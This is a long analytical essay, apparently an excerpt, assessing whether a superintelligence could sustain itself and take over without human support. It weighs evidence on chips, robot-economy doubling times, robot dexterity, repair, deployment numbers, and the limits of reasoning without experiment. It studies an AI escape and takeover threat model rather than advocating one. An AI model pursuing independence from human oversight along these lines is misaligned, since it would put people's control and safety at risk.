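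Relying on outside suppliers for chips is a much bigger problem for an AI than for a lunar mine. The mine needs only a few processors to control its diggers, and a rocket could deliver a lifetime's supply. An AI population runs on chips and needs more of them to grow, so chips are a large part of what it has to produce. Older and simpler designs would be easier to make, but each calculation would take more electricity and hardware.

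Inherited chips could still keep a superintelligence running for many years. If they failed at random, with an average life of ten years, about 37 per cent would still work after ten years and 14 per cent after twenty, provided the power and cooling held out. That would be enough for the system to keep working out how to restart a chip factory, and might be enough for it to restart one if it already had robots that could work there.

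### Yamakawa's ratings of 21 technologies

In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, tried to rate how far machines are from managing all this. The paper lists 21 "self-sustaining technologies", including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply, sensing and communication. Yamakawa made the list by asking ChatGPT what AI and robots would need to last without human help, then adding to its answers from his own knowledge.

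Yamakawa also used chatbots to produce the ratings. They scored each technology from 1 (solvable within a few months or years) to 5 (might take more than a century), with separate scores for AI with full human support, remote support, no support on Earth and no support in space. He did this five times, three with versions of ChatGPT and two with Google's Gemini.

In four of the runs, the technologies were rated harder as human help decreased, with self-replication and resource acquisition among the hardest. For AI working alone on Earth, two of these runs put many of the technologies a century or more away. The other two put nearly everything except self-replication and ethical abilities several decades to a century away. The second Gemini run reversed the pattern, rating AI alone in space as the easiest case, with most technologies a few decades away, and full human support as the hardest.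 Yamakawa suggests reasons space might help, such as plentiful sunlight and fewer regulations, but the same model gave the opposite answer in the previous run.

Yamakawa concludes that full independence without human support would probably take more than a century at the current level of technology, though he warns against trusting the ratings too much. They are best read as a summary of what people had written about these technologies by the early 2020s, since the chatbots did not calculate anything about chip factories or robot lifetimes. The four chatbots were also trained on much the same text, so their similar answers are not independent evidence. Some of the items are unnecessary for survival, since an AI that never learned human ethics could still maintain a power station. The list is more useful than the scores because it separates problems that better software might solve from those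 that require new hardware.

### How fast a robot economy could double

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives a far shorter timescale than Yamakawa, but for a different process. Yamakawa considered how long the technology would take to develop, while Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates how fast robots could multiply once they could do all physical work as well as people. It expects a stage of AI-directed human labour to come first. After that, a large set of factories and machines would jointly produce more of everything in the set, though no single robot would copy itself. Forethought's main estimate is that this set could double in about a year at first, although an appendix also gives "a few years". For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

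The first of Forethought's two calculations starts from existing factories. In 2022 American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the article prints both figures as billions). If all that output were new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Forethought adjusts this estimate to account for human labour, which makes up roughly half the cost of producing capital, and for the time it takes to build complex factories. But automated factories could run day and night, and superhuman management might make them two to four times as productive. With these adjustments, the doubling time is roughly one year or less.

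The second calculation estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would earn back a $100,000 price in five months. Forethought considers this too simple because the price depends on the factory already existing. A robot population that doubled every few months would have to build new factories in weeks, at great expense. Including that expense lengthens the estimate to one or two years, and removing the cost of human office work and design shortens it to about one year. Forethought gives this method less weight than the first.

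Growth would then speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles, based on experience in other industries. It uses animals to estimate the upper limit on the growth rate. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so it suggests that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. Energy would limit the number of robots. If 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth powered robots as efficient as the human body, there could be 100 trillion of them.

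The initial estimate of a year is probably too short, even for robots as good as Forethought assumes. The $5.4 trillion leaves out the capital in the mines, power stations and transport that manufacturing depends on. A self-sufficient economy would have to double that capital too, and electricity and mining need more capital for each dollar of output than most factories do. Forethought points out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, but their makers could draw on a much larger economy for nearly everything they needed.

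Neither calculation accounts for robots wearing out. Doubling in a year corresponds to a growth rate of about 0.69 per year. If that is the rate before wear, the number of robots would double in 1.4 years if each lasted five years, and in 3.6 years if each lasted two. If each lasted only one year, robots would wear out faster than they were replaced, and eventually none would be left. The second calculation also values a robot's work at today's wages. The millionth robot would earn much less than the first if there were not enough tools, materials and factory floor for it to use.

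A robot economy could also grow only as fast as its slowest essential part. Forethought acknowledges that one type of capital might improve more slowly than robots and hold back the rest. Chip factories are an obvious candidate, because they take years to build and their machines have long supply chains. On raw materials, Forethought replies that shortages have never capped economic growth, since people found substitutes, improved efficiency or dug deeper. That is a fair answer for an economy that doubles every few decades, but it is less reassuring for one that doubles every year, which would double five times before a mine that took five years to open produced anything.

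The comparison with animals also has a closure problem. A fruit fly reproduces quickly because it lives on fruit and yeast, which contain sugars, proteins and vitamins already made by other organisms. It is closer to von Neumann's first machine, which was surrounded by finished parts, than to a factory that starts from ore. Forethought also concedes that nobody can program a fruit fly to build arbitrary machines. Plants are a better comparison because they grow from sunlight, air and minerals, and some small ones double within days, but no plant makes steel or computer chips.

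These objections weaken the claim about speed much more than the claim that a robot economy could grow. A population that doubled every ten years would still be about a thousand times larger after a century, and one that only replaced its losses could survive indefinitely. Forethought starts from a larger assumption, that robots can already do everything a human body can do. Lee estimates that going from a working humanoid prototype to a large, affordable population of humanoids would take ten to twenty years, and that period comes before Forethought's calculation begins.

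## Robot bodies today: hands, control, repair and numbers

The humanoid robots on sale at the end of 2026 fall well short of the ones Forethought assumes. They can walk, dance and pick things up, but most do little useful work. Cotra and Lee agreed on this in their debate but disagreed about why. Cotra suspects that the robots mainly lack good control, as she thinks self-driving cars did. If she is right, a superintelligence could make good use of bodies that people have already built. Lee thinks the bodies are a separate problem that a better controller would still face, because their hands are clumsy and they need charging and repair too often.

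### Hands

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to steady pressure and others to changes in it, and sensors in the muscles and tendons register stretch and force. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* compares the human hand with one robot hand that has 17 touch sensors and another, from the Chinese company Unitree, that has 94. Robot hands are also weaker than human hands. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry 9 kilograms and the Shadow Dexterous Hand could carry 4. Some of these designs are more than a decade old, so the best hands of 2026 may do better.

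The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in his September 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that robot companies are not collecting the data that would make their robots dexterous. The companies hope to repeat machine learning's success with speech, images and text by gathering huge numbers of examples and letting a neural network find the patterns. Brooks replies that in those fields engineers already knew how to record the signal in a form that kept what people need. Telephone engineers, for instance, had worked out which parts of a voice a listener must hear to understand it. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and play back touch. Figure and Tesla, two American makers of humanoids, train their robots largely on video of people at work, which shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press.

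Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles, drops a match she cannot pick up again, and takes about four times as long. She still lights a match, using her eyes and the feeling left in the rest of her hand. The films are therefore stronger evidence that touch makes handling fast and reliable than that it is indispensable.

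Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, described a common reply to Brooks. A self-driving car's cameras are worse than human eyes, but the car also has radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A robot hand might likewise combine a crude pressure sensor with infrared or other sensors that people lack. Some researchers have begun to collect the data Brooks wants. A group at MIT fixed a robot hand to a glove, so that it moves with the wearer's hand. The wearer feels forces at the joints while the robot's fingers record what they touch.

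Robots may also need less dexterity than people have. Lee suggested that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if the world's machines were redesigned with bigger knobs. Industry has long adapted to robots' simple hands. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s, and Brooks notes that packaging has changed to suit robots that lift with suction cups. Such redesign would help an AI that was building new factories, but an AI that inherited a chip factory would have to work with cables and fasteners sized for human fingers.

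Brooks also writes that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. ARIA, a British research funding agency, is paying for work on artificial muscles and skins that might help. Inference Magazine expects AI to speed up such projects by suggesting materials and layouts, but simulation is a poor substitute for testing a material through a month of hard use. Brooks's own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in doubting humanoids, just as humanoid makers have one in promoting them.

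### Control

A robot's controller, or policy, turns camera images and joint positions into movements. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that learn from experience, describes the main ways to train one. In imitation learning, a person steers the robot through a task many times and a neural network learns to copy the movements. Small errors can carry the gripper into positions that no demonstration covered, so people often take over when the robot goes wrong and add their corrections to the training data. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions and receives a score for each result. These trials are easier to run in simulation, but simulation leaves out some of the physics of contact and wear. Developers of general-purpose robot models usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it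 further on robot data.

In September 2026 it emerged that a model built for other purposes could also control robots. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, the company's new general model, to a robot arm and some paintbrushes. After five attempts, the model produced a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that the arm costs about $150 and gives the results of two other tests. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

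Nvidia tested Astra on a benchmark of simulated handling tasks. Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) reported that Astra succeeded 66.3 per cent of the time when it controlled the robot directly and 74.8 per cent when it worked through OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Specialised robot models scored 51.0 per cent on the same benchmark, according to O'Shei's *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (2026). OpenAI has since disbanded its robotics team and moved the researchers into its general groups.

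These rates are still low for work with many steps. If a job took ten actions and each succeeded 74.8 per cent of the time, the robot would finish it about 5 per cent of the time. One retry at each step would raise that to about 52 per cent, assuming that a failed attempt did no damage and the second was no more likely to fail. A controller that can notice and undo its mistakes is therefore much more useful than its success rate on single actions suggests.

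Robot companies found a similar limit to what Astra could do. Xu Huazhe, the founder of one of them, said in 澎湃新闻's *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子* (2026) that earlier models would bring the gripper near an object and then flail. Astra could pick up a chopstick, turn it and hand it over, but it could not push something with the chopstick, stack boxes or fold clothes. Xu concluded that Astra can identify an object, locate it and work out how to reach it, but is much weaker at predicting how the object will respond to force.

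This is roughly what we would expect from Brooks's argument, since cameras reveal little about contact forces. Slowness could also explain some of the failures. Huxiu reported that when Astra directly controlled the legs of a four-legged robot, at 50 commands a second, the robot ran for only five seconds because the model could not compute fast enough. In the tests with arms, Astra chose where the gripper should go and ordinary software worked out the joint angles. O'Shei adds that a factory robot cannot depend on a distant data centre if losing the connection would leave it without control. Several of the company founders expect large models to plan the work and small, fast ones to carry out the movements. A superintelligence could presumably train the small models itself, if it had the data.

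Where that data comes from matters for premise 4, the claim that the necessary knowledge comes only from physical experiment. Wang Qian, who runs a Chinese company that trains specialised robot models, denies that Astra's skill is a by-product of general intelligence. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic had been buying large amounts of robot data since early 2025, and that models became good at programming by training on code, not by getting better at conversation (赵, 2026, *GPT-6能取代具身模型？*). According to Huxiu, the Anthropic team that tests Claude on robot dogs and drones instead expects control of bodies to come from general capability, without special training. Wang has a commercial interest in his view, but if he is right, a superintelligence that had learned only from text would have to practise or use recordings of others practising, and it could inherit a great many of those.

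A new benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), may help to settle this. Language models control a simulated Unitree humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. This comes closer than most tests to Cotra's question of whether an AI can work out an unfamiliar job by trying it.

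### Robots that improve their own learning

A robot can get better at a task without getting better at learning. Luo and colleagues give the example of an arm that keeps missing a grasp. The arm improves if somebody adds corrected grasps to its training data, but if the system changes its rule for choosing which failures to correct, it may also learn other tasks faster. For recursive self-improvement, the physical counterpart of Good's intelligence explosion, the lessons from earlier repairs must also make the system better at revising its own learning, and the improved system must then help produce its own next improvement.

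In the studies they reviewed, mostly of robot arms, robots improved their behaviour, passed on data or skills that helped later learning, and improved the learning procedure itself. None of the studies has yet isolated a gain from recursion, which would require comparing a system with an otherwise identical one that lacked the knowledge gained in earlier rounds. Some existing systems may therefore already benefit slightly from recursion.

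In ENPIRE, one of the systems in the review, AI coding agents rewrite the software that trains real robots and then test the changes on them. Going from one robot and one agent to eight of each cut the time needed to learn to push a T-shaped block into position from about five hours to two, and the time needed to learn to insert a pin from more than 90 minutes to about 40. Learning was thus a little over twice as fast with eight times as many robots, and each robot spent more time idle. The system also needs safety limits, reset routines and checks of success to be in place before the agents start.

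Resets are a large part of the work in physical trials. A program can begin each trial from a fresh copy, but after a physical trial somebody or something must put the objects back. If a robot knocks a part out of reach, the experiment stops until a person arrives. Safety limits also need retesting after a controller is revised, because it may move the robot in ways the old limits don't cover. Hardware wear is harder to deal with, since grippers degrade, sensors drift out of calibration, and restoring earlier software does not repair a gripper. Each lesson about how to learn can take a whole round of such trials, so a system collects these lessons much more slowly than lessons about a single movement.

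Robots can also misjudge their own results. In a simulated study that the review describes, an AI agent saved a faulty test of whether an attempt had succeeded. The test counted 699 later attempts as successes, but 91 per cent of them had failed. That run finished with a success rate of 4.6 per cent, against 15.5 and 23.6 per cent for two similar runs without the faulty test. A superintelligence would probably catch such an error sooner and could plan more informative trials, but it would still have to wait for the arm to move and for somebody to replace worn parts.

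### Repair

In the debate, Lee said a human body can work for 10 to 30 years, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days. He gave these figures as illustrations, not measurements. It is hard to say how closely the humanoids of 2026 match his description, because robot makers publish prices and sales much more readily than failure rates.

Humanoids are hard to keep working because they have so many parts, whatever the exact failure rates. Suppose a robot has 30 motors, each of which fails on average once in five years. One will fail about every two months. To average a year between motor failures, the robot would need motors that lasted 30 years, and a hand with jointed fingers adds many more motors or cables that can break. Charging also reduces the number of robots that can work at once. A robot that runs for two hours and then charges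 for two works half the time, unless it can swap batteries.

A robot fleet could tolerate frequent breakdowns if robots could do the repairs. If each robot worked for 60 hours between failures and needed six hours of skilled repair, repairs would take up about 9 per cent of the fleet's working time. At 600 hours between failures, the share would fall to 1 per cent. But repairs involve threading cables, seating connectors and turning small screws, the kind of contact work that Astra failed at in the tests. If robots can't do this work, people have to, which makes poor durability a much bigger problem.

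Lee's favourite example is a much simpler machine, the Starship delivery robot, a box on wheels that carries lunches at four miles an hour. When he saw these robots six years before the debate, they worked well and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, and suspects some combination of thin profits, maintenance labour and the engineering needed to make the robots easier to repair. For most factory tasks, he expects a fixed robot that does 90 per cent of the work, with a person to bring it the parts, to remain cheaper than a humanoid.

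### Numbers

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 per cent more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China accounted for 354,000 of them. Most of these robots are arms or other equipment built for a narrow range of jobs. The Federation expects factories to install 655,000 in 2026.

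Humanoids are far fewer, and nobody knows exactly how many there are. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three counts of shipments in the first half of 2026. One research firm estimated 19,100 worldwide, another, Counterpoint, estimated more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports a count of nearly 25,000 from a third firm, IDC. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports the highest figure, more than 40,000 for China, from another Chinese industry body. These organizations may define humanoids differently, for example by including or excluding robots with arms and a torso but wheels instead of legs.

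Company filings provide a check on industry estimates. UBTech, a specialist in factory robots, reported selling 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). Counterpoint had estimated about a thousand. Unitree sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, nearly all in 2025, according to its prospectus, as Xinhua reported in *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). By August 2026 the company said it had built about 18,000 in total, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). Counterpoint's industry-wide total passed 38,000 in the first nine months of the year.

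Few of these robots do factory work. More than 60 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, 杨 (2026) reported in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. Another 19 per cent went to guiding visitors and shoppers, 13 per cent to manufacturing and 5 per cent to logistics. By Counterpoint's count, manufacturers received about 2,900 humanoids in those six months, and they probably installed more than a hundred times as many industrial robots in the same period. Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

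Cotra asked Lee whether one could extrapolate once everybody agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. Starting from 50,000 a year, makers would build about 26 million robots in nine years. Three quarters of these would be less than two years old, so most would still be running even if robots had short working lives, as long as output kept doubling. Wear would matter more once output levelled off. Lee accepted that output and costs would be predictable by then, but said that how soon the robots would become easy to repair would not be. The doubling is also uncertain. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that investment in Chinese humanoid companies fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June 2026 to 8.7 billion in October.

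### Robots that help to make robots

The Japanese company FANUC has used its own robots to make more robots since the early 2000s, on lines that can run for long periods without staff. People still design the robots, maintain the lines and run the businesses that supply many of the materials and components. On the scale of demonstrations that the NASA team proposed, FANUC's production is well beyond assembling a copy from a kit, but far from making one from ore.

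Humanoids have begun to work on some of the parts that robots and computers need. 杨 reported that AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, has groups of its G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. 杨 also reported that a wheeled robot from another company, Galbot, passed its acceptance test at the battery maker CATL in March 2026. AgiBot is also trying out the G2 on a line that tests chips. AgiBot says it has more than 1,000 robots working in Chinese factories, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., but many of the projects are still trials. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) describes leading makers using robots on "trial factory lines". There is no well-documented case of humanoids building other humanoids, let alone without people.

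### Telling bad brains from bad bodies

A reader who commented on the Inference Magazine essay proposed treating whatever a skilled person can do through a robot as the minimum a superintelligence could do with it. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control in hours, and an AI that could not do at least as well would hardly count as superintelligent. Somebody could test this by giving a person the same arm and cameras that Astra had and asking them to fit the puzzle piece. If the person managed it easily, the problem would be control, but if they failed too, the arm or its sensors might be at fault.

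Remote control is an imperfect test because the operator's equipment has its own limits. Benjie Holson, a roboticist whom Brooks quotes, writes that operators get no force feedback from the robot's wrists and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. Judging from videos, he guesses they can place things to within one to three centimetres. An AI might do more with the same body because it could move every finger separately and read force sensors directly, though only the sensors the hand has.

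Cotra and Lee each said what would change their minds. Cotra would expect self-sufficient AI later if general robot control stagnated for a couple of years. She also wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem would be cost, which usually falls as production grows. The results with Astra support her view, because a better model got much more out of cheap existing hardware.

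Lee is watching the number of humanoids and their abilities, but above all their price and how easy they are to repair. He said that rapid growth in numbers would be a sign he was wrong, even if the robots were "not amazing". Shipments in the first half of 2026 were about four times those of a year earlier, and Unitree's cheapest humanoid now costs $4,900, so the evidence on numbers and price supports Cotra more than it did. But Lee also expected humanoids to take over a growing share of ordinary jobs if full automation was coming, and most of the new ones went to stages, laboratories and shops. His doubts about durability remain largely untested. Maintenance records from humanoids working full factory shifts would be the most useful evidence, because they would show how often each robot broke down and whether a person had to fix it.

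## What can be reasoned out and what needs experiment

A superintelligence with tireless robots would still need to know how to use them. Premise 3 of the embodiment argument is that building bodies and overcoming living opponents takes empirical knowledge that nobody has yet recorded. Premise 4 is that only physical experiment can supply this knowledge. Both premises would be weaker if a sufficiently clever reader could infer most of it from what people have already written and measured.

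Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for Wired, argued that no intelligence could figure out the human body "simply by reading all the known scientific literature in the world today" and then thinking about it. Experiments produce contradictory results, which take more experiments to sort out. Nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism, so work on living organisms takes days, months or years. He added that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

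Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would accelerate science, and that simulations could pick out the most promising experiments. He argues against the idea that progress would be instant. His essay is consistent with an AI mastering human biology after ten years of experiments, so it supports a delay more than an absolute barrier. His examples, curing cancer and ageing, are also harder than much of what a takeover would require. An AI doesn't need to know how cells age to run a mine, and armies killed people for thousands of years without understanding the body.

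### What the existing literature could yield

Scientists publish far more than any person can read, so some discoveries may need no new data. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers linked fish oil to thinner blood, while another described unusually thick blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition that makes the fingers cold and numb. The two groups hardly ever cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help, and a small trial published three years later found that it helped some patients. A superintelligence could look for such connections across the whole of science. But Swanson got only a good hypothesis from reading the papers, and doctors had to give people fish oil to test it.

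*Think Twice* (2013), an online reply to Kelly's original essay on thinkism, argues that people often miss conclusions they already have the means to reach. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, yet the first recorded flight came in 1783. The reply also describes a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a 6-by-7-pixel portrait, which contains about 168 bits. Perhaps scientific breakthroughs also need less data than people assume.

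The Napoleon result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the participants already knew his face and only had to choose among the faces they remembered. Choosing one face from 10,000 takes about 13 bits, and the portrait contained more than that. A little data can be enough to pick the right answer from a short list, but a person who had never seen Napoleon could not have reconstructed his face from the portrait.

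### Gravity from a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of superintelligence, made a much bolder claim in his 2008 online short story "That Alien Message". Its characters are brilliant people who have years to study each picture they receive from a much slower world. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "under direct consideration" by the third frame. He adds that it might guess the theory from a single frame if it also saw how a blade of grass bends.

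titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied by working through what the frames would show. From two frames in which the apple had turned slightly, a machine could notice how the patches of red shifted and infer a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame could suggest that the apple was speeding up. After that, each new frame would add less, and frame 2,001 would show almost nothing new.

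The frames would not show that masses attract each other. Two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's theory. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is less than three trillionths of a newton, which would move each apple by about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure for this distance is about ten times smaller, apparently because the force was not divided by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts to measure this kind of attraction in the 1790s.

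The machine would also have to consider rival explanations, such as the ground exerting a constant force on everything or the camera being on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation is not the simplest guess, because it requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. General relativity would be even harder to confirm, because it differs from Newton's theory in effects such as a slight shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers detected with telescopes and long records. titotal notes that the apple and grass in the post's pictures are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory.

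The spaceship partly supports Yudkowsky, though. Einstein started from the observation that somebody in a small closed room cannot tell gravity from acceleration, so a machine that seriously considered the spaceship possibility would have one of his main ideas.

Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky wrote that general relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", while titotal argues against the stronger claim that the machine would consider it fairly likely. titotal also accepts that an AI could work out the laws of physics much faster than people did if it had the same information, and that no real AI would be limited to two pictures. A fast mind could think of the right theory early, but it would need suitable measurements to distinguish it from the alternatives. Biologists have already published an enormous number of measurements, so premise 3 depends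 on how many of them are suitable.

### Rival theories, hidden causes and slow simulations

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows why even a large amount of data may not settle a question. For two theories *A* and *B*,

odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data | *A*) / P(data | *B*),

where P(data | *A*) is how probable the data would be if *A* were true. If both theories predict the data equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. More data of the same kind won't help. A cleverer mind might notice that one theory is simpler, which affects the odds before the data, or find a prediction on which the theories differ. But if nobody has measured that prediction, somebody has to.

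Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives the example of the Higgs boson. Physicists predicted the particle in 1964 by reasoning from what they knew, but did not detect it until 2012. Many of them assumed in the meantime that it existed, and a superintelligence could likewise act on a theory that it considered 90 per cent likely to be true. Its action would then test the theory, and such actions would fail about one time in ten.

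Data can also show that two things go together without showing whether one causes the other. People with more HDL, or "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, and researchers long hoped that raising HDL would prevent them. Several drugs that raised it brought no benefit, and Pfizer stopped a large trial of one of them, torcetrapib, in 2006 because more patients taking it were dying than in the control group. HDL may mostly be a sign of good health rather than a cause of it.

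Researchers can sometimes identify causes without intervening. In 2012 geneticists reported that people born with a gene variant that raises HDL have no fewer heart attacks than other people. Chance largely determines who inherits the variant, so the comparison worked rather like a randomized trial, but it required only DNA samples and medical records. A superintelligence would presumably find many more of these natural experiments, but only where the relevant factor had varied naturally and somebody had recorded the result.

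If experiments are slow, a superintelligence might try simulating them. Kelly objects that a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out, and somebody has to check against the real thing whether the omission matters. A rough calculation shows how much a simulation of a cell has to leave out. Atom-by-atom simulations usually advance in steps of about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). A small bacterium contains about 100 billion atoms and can divide in 20 minutes, so simulating one division would take 6 × 10¹⁷ steps. At a thousand operations per atom per step, a computer performing a billion billion operations a second would need about two million years.

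A superintelligence would look for shortcuts in simulating a bacterium. It could often treat the water, which contains most of the bacterium's atoms, as a uniform fluid rather than as separate molecules. But comparing the simulation with real bacteria is the surest way to learn which shortcuts are safe.

Some systems also magnify small errors. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. Living things are often easier to predict in this respect because they correct many disturbances. A doctor can predict that a healthy patient's temperature will be close to 37 degrees tomorrow without simulating the patient's cells.

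### Whether living things can be modelled at all

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make a much stronger claim than Kelly. They argue that an AI with human-level general intelligence would require a software emulation of the human brain and nervous system, and that this would require a mathematical model that could predict what the brain does. The brain is a complex system, and they hold that an adequate model of a complex system is mathematically impossible, not just beyond current technology.

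They see the same difficulty across biology, because almost every process in a living thing has a very large number of causes. They allow some exceptions in a footnote, including models of infectious diseases and of how antibiotics act. If they are right, a superintelligence could rarely predict how an organism would respond to something new and would have to find out by experiment, as premise 4 says. But they also think superintelligence is impossible, so they would reject the embodiment question before reaching premise 4.

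Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that "cannot" may mean either that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems or that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert that no method could exist, but give evidence only that nobody knows one now. They offer nothing like the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and they rely partly on the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, adds that a model does not have to be perfect to be useful. Engineers build steam engines that they cannot analyse exactly, and people manage daily life with very incomplete knowledge of the world.

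Rapaport's argument is stronger. Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would never master conversation, because no adequate mathematical model of language was possible, but language models have since become fluent without a complete theory of language. Their claim about biology would also apply to human scientists, who nevertheless developed vaccines while knowing very little about the immune system. To gain an advantage over people, an AI would only need better partial models than people have. Still, a model with more causes generally takes more measurements to get right.

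### Counting the tests

How long experiments would delay a superintelligence depends on how many it needs and how many it can run at once. Suppose there are a million equally likely explanations of some process in a cell, and one of them is right. Testing them one by one would take about half a million tests on average. An ideal yes/no test rules out half the remaining explanations, so 20 tests are enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Intelligence makes an enormous difference here, because designing tests that divide the possibilities so evenly takes a great deal of insight. But even a perfect mind could not reliably find the answer with fewer than 20 yes/no tests.

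If finding the answer takes 20 tests and each round of testing takes six weeks, a laboratory that runs one test per round needs 120 weeks, while one that runs ten per round needs 12 weeks.

The shorter figure assumes that the researchers can choose ten useful tests before seeing any results. They could do this in principle by numbering the explanations in binary and using each test to find one digit, but few experiments would divide the explanations so neatly. A biologist may have to find out which protein is involved before making a mutant that lacks it, and then see how the mutant behaves before choosing the next test. If every test depends on the previous result, the work takes 120 weeks again, however many robots are available.

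Unreliable answers also add to the number of tests. An answer that is wrong with probability *p* provides only

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. If one answer in ten is wrong, each test provides about 0.53 bits, and the researchers need about 38 tests. If one in four is wrong, they need about 106, which would take more than 12 years at one test per round. This assumes that the errors are random. If the laboratory has mislabelled its cells, repeating the test may give the same wrong answer every time.

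The worst problem is a list that omits the true explanation. Twenty yes/no answers can form 1,048,576 patterns, and a million of these correspond to an explanation on the list. The tests would therefore probably select a wrong explanation, with no sign of error. The researchers would discover the mistake only if they went on to test that explanation's predictions, and they would then have to think of new explanations.

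Real experiments can also be more informative than those in the example. A DNA sequencer gives much more than a yes or no, and a test with a thousand equally likely outcomes can narrow the list about as much as ten yes/no tests. Earlier research may already have ruled out most of the list. *Think Twice* suggests that an AI could accelerate research by running experiments faster, more efficiently and in parallel, and by choosing the most useful ones. The metabolic limit Kelly describes applies mainly to speed, and it depends on the organism. Twenty rounds take less than a month with bacteria that grow overnight, but about 50 years if each round follows mice through their natural lives.

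Luuk, who works at Pfizer, uses a simple model to estimate how much intelligence could speed up such a search. An agent chooses the best available test with probability β, which represents its intelligence, and otherwise chooses at random. If a share *r* of the available tests would be productive, the chance that it chooses a productive one is

β + (1 − β)*r*.

If one test in ten is productive, an agent with an intelligence (β) of 0.9 has a 91 per cent chance of choosing a productive test, and an agent with a β of 0.1 has a 19 per cent chance. The more intelligent agent is therefore about five times as fast. Its advantage grows as productive tests become rarer, but it can never be more than nine times as fast, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose the best test took 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when each test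 was a hundred times faster.

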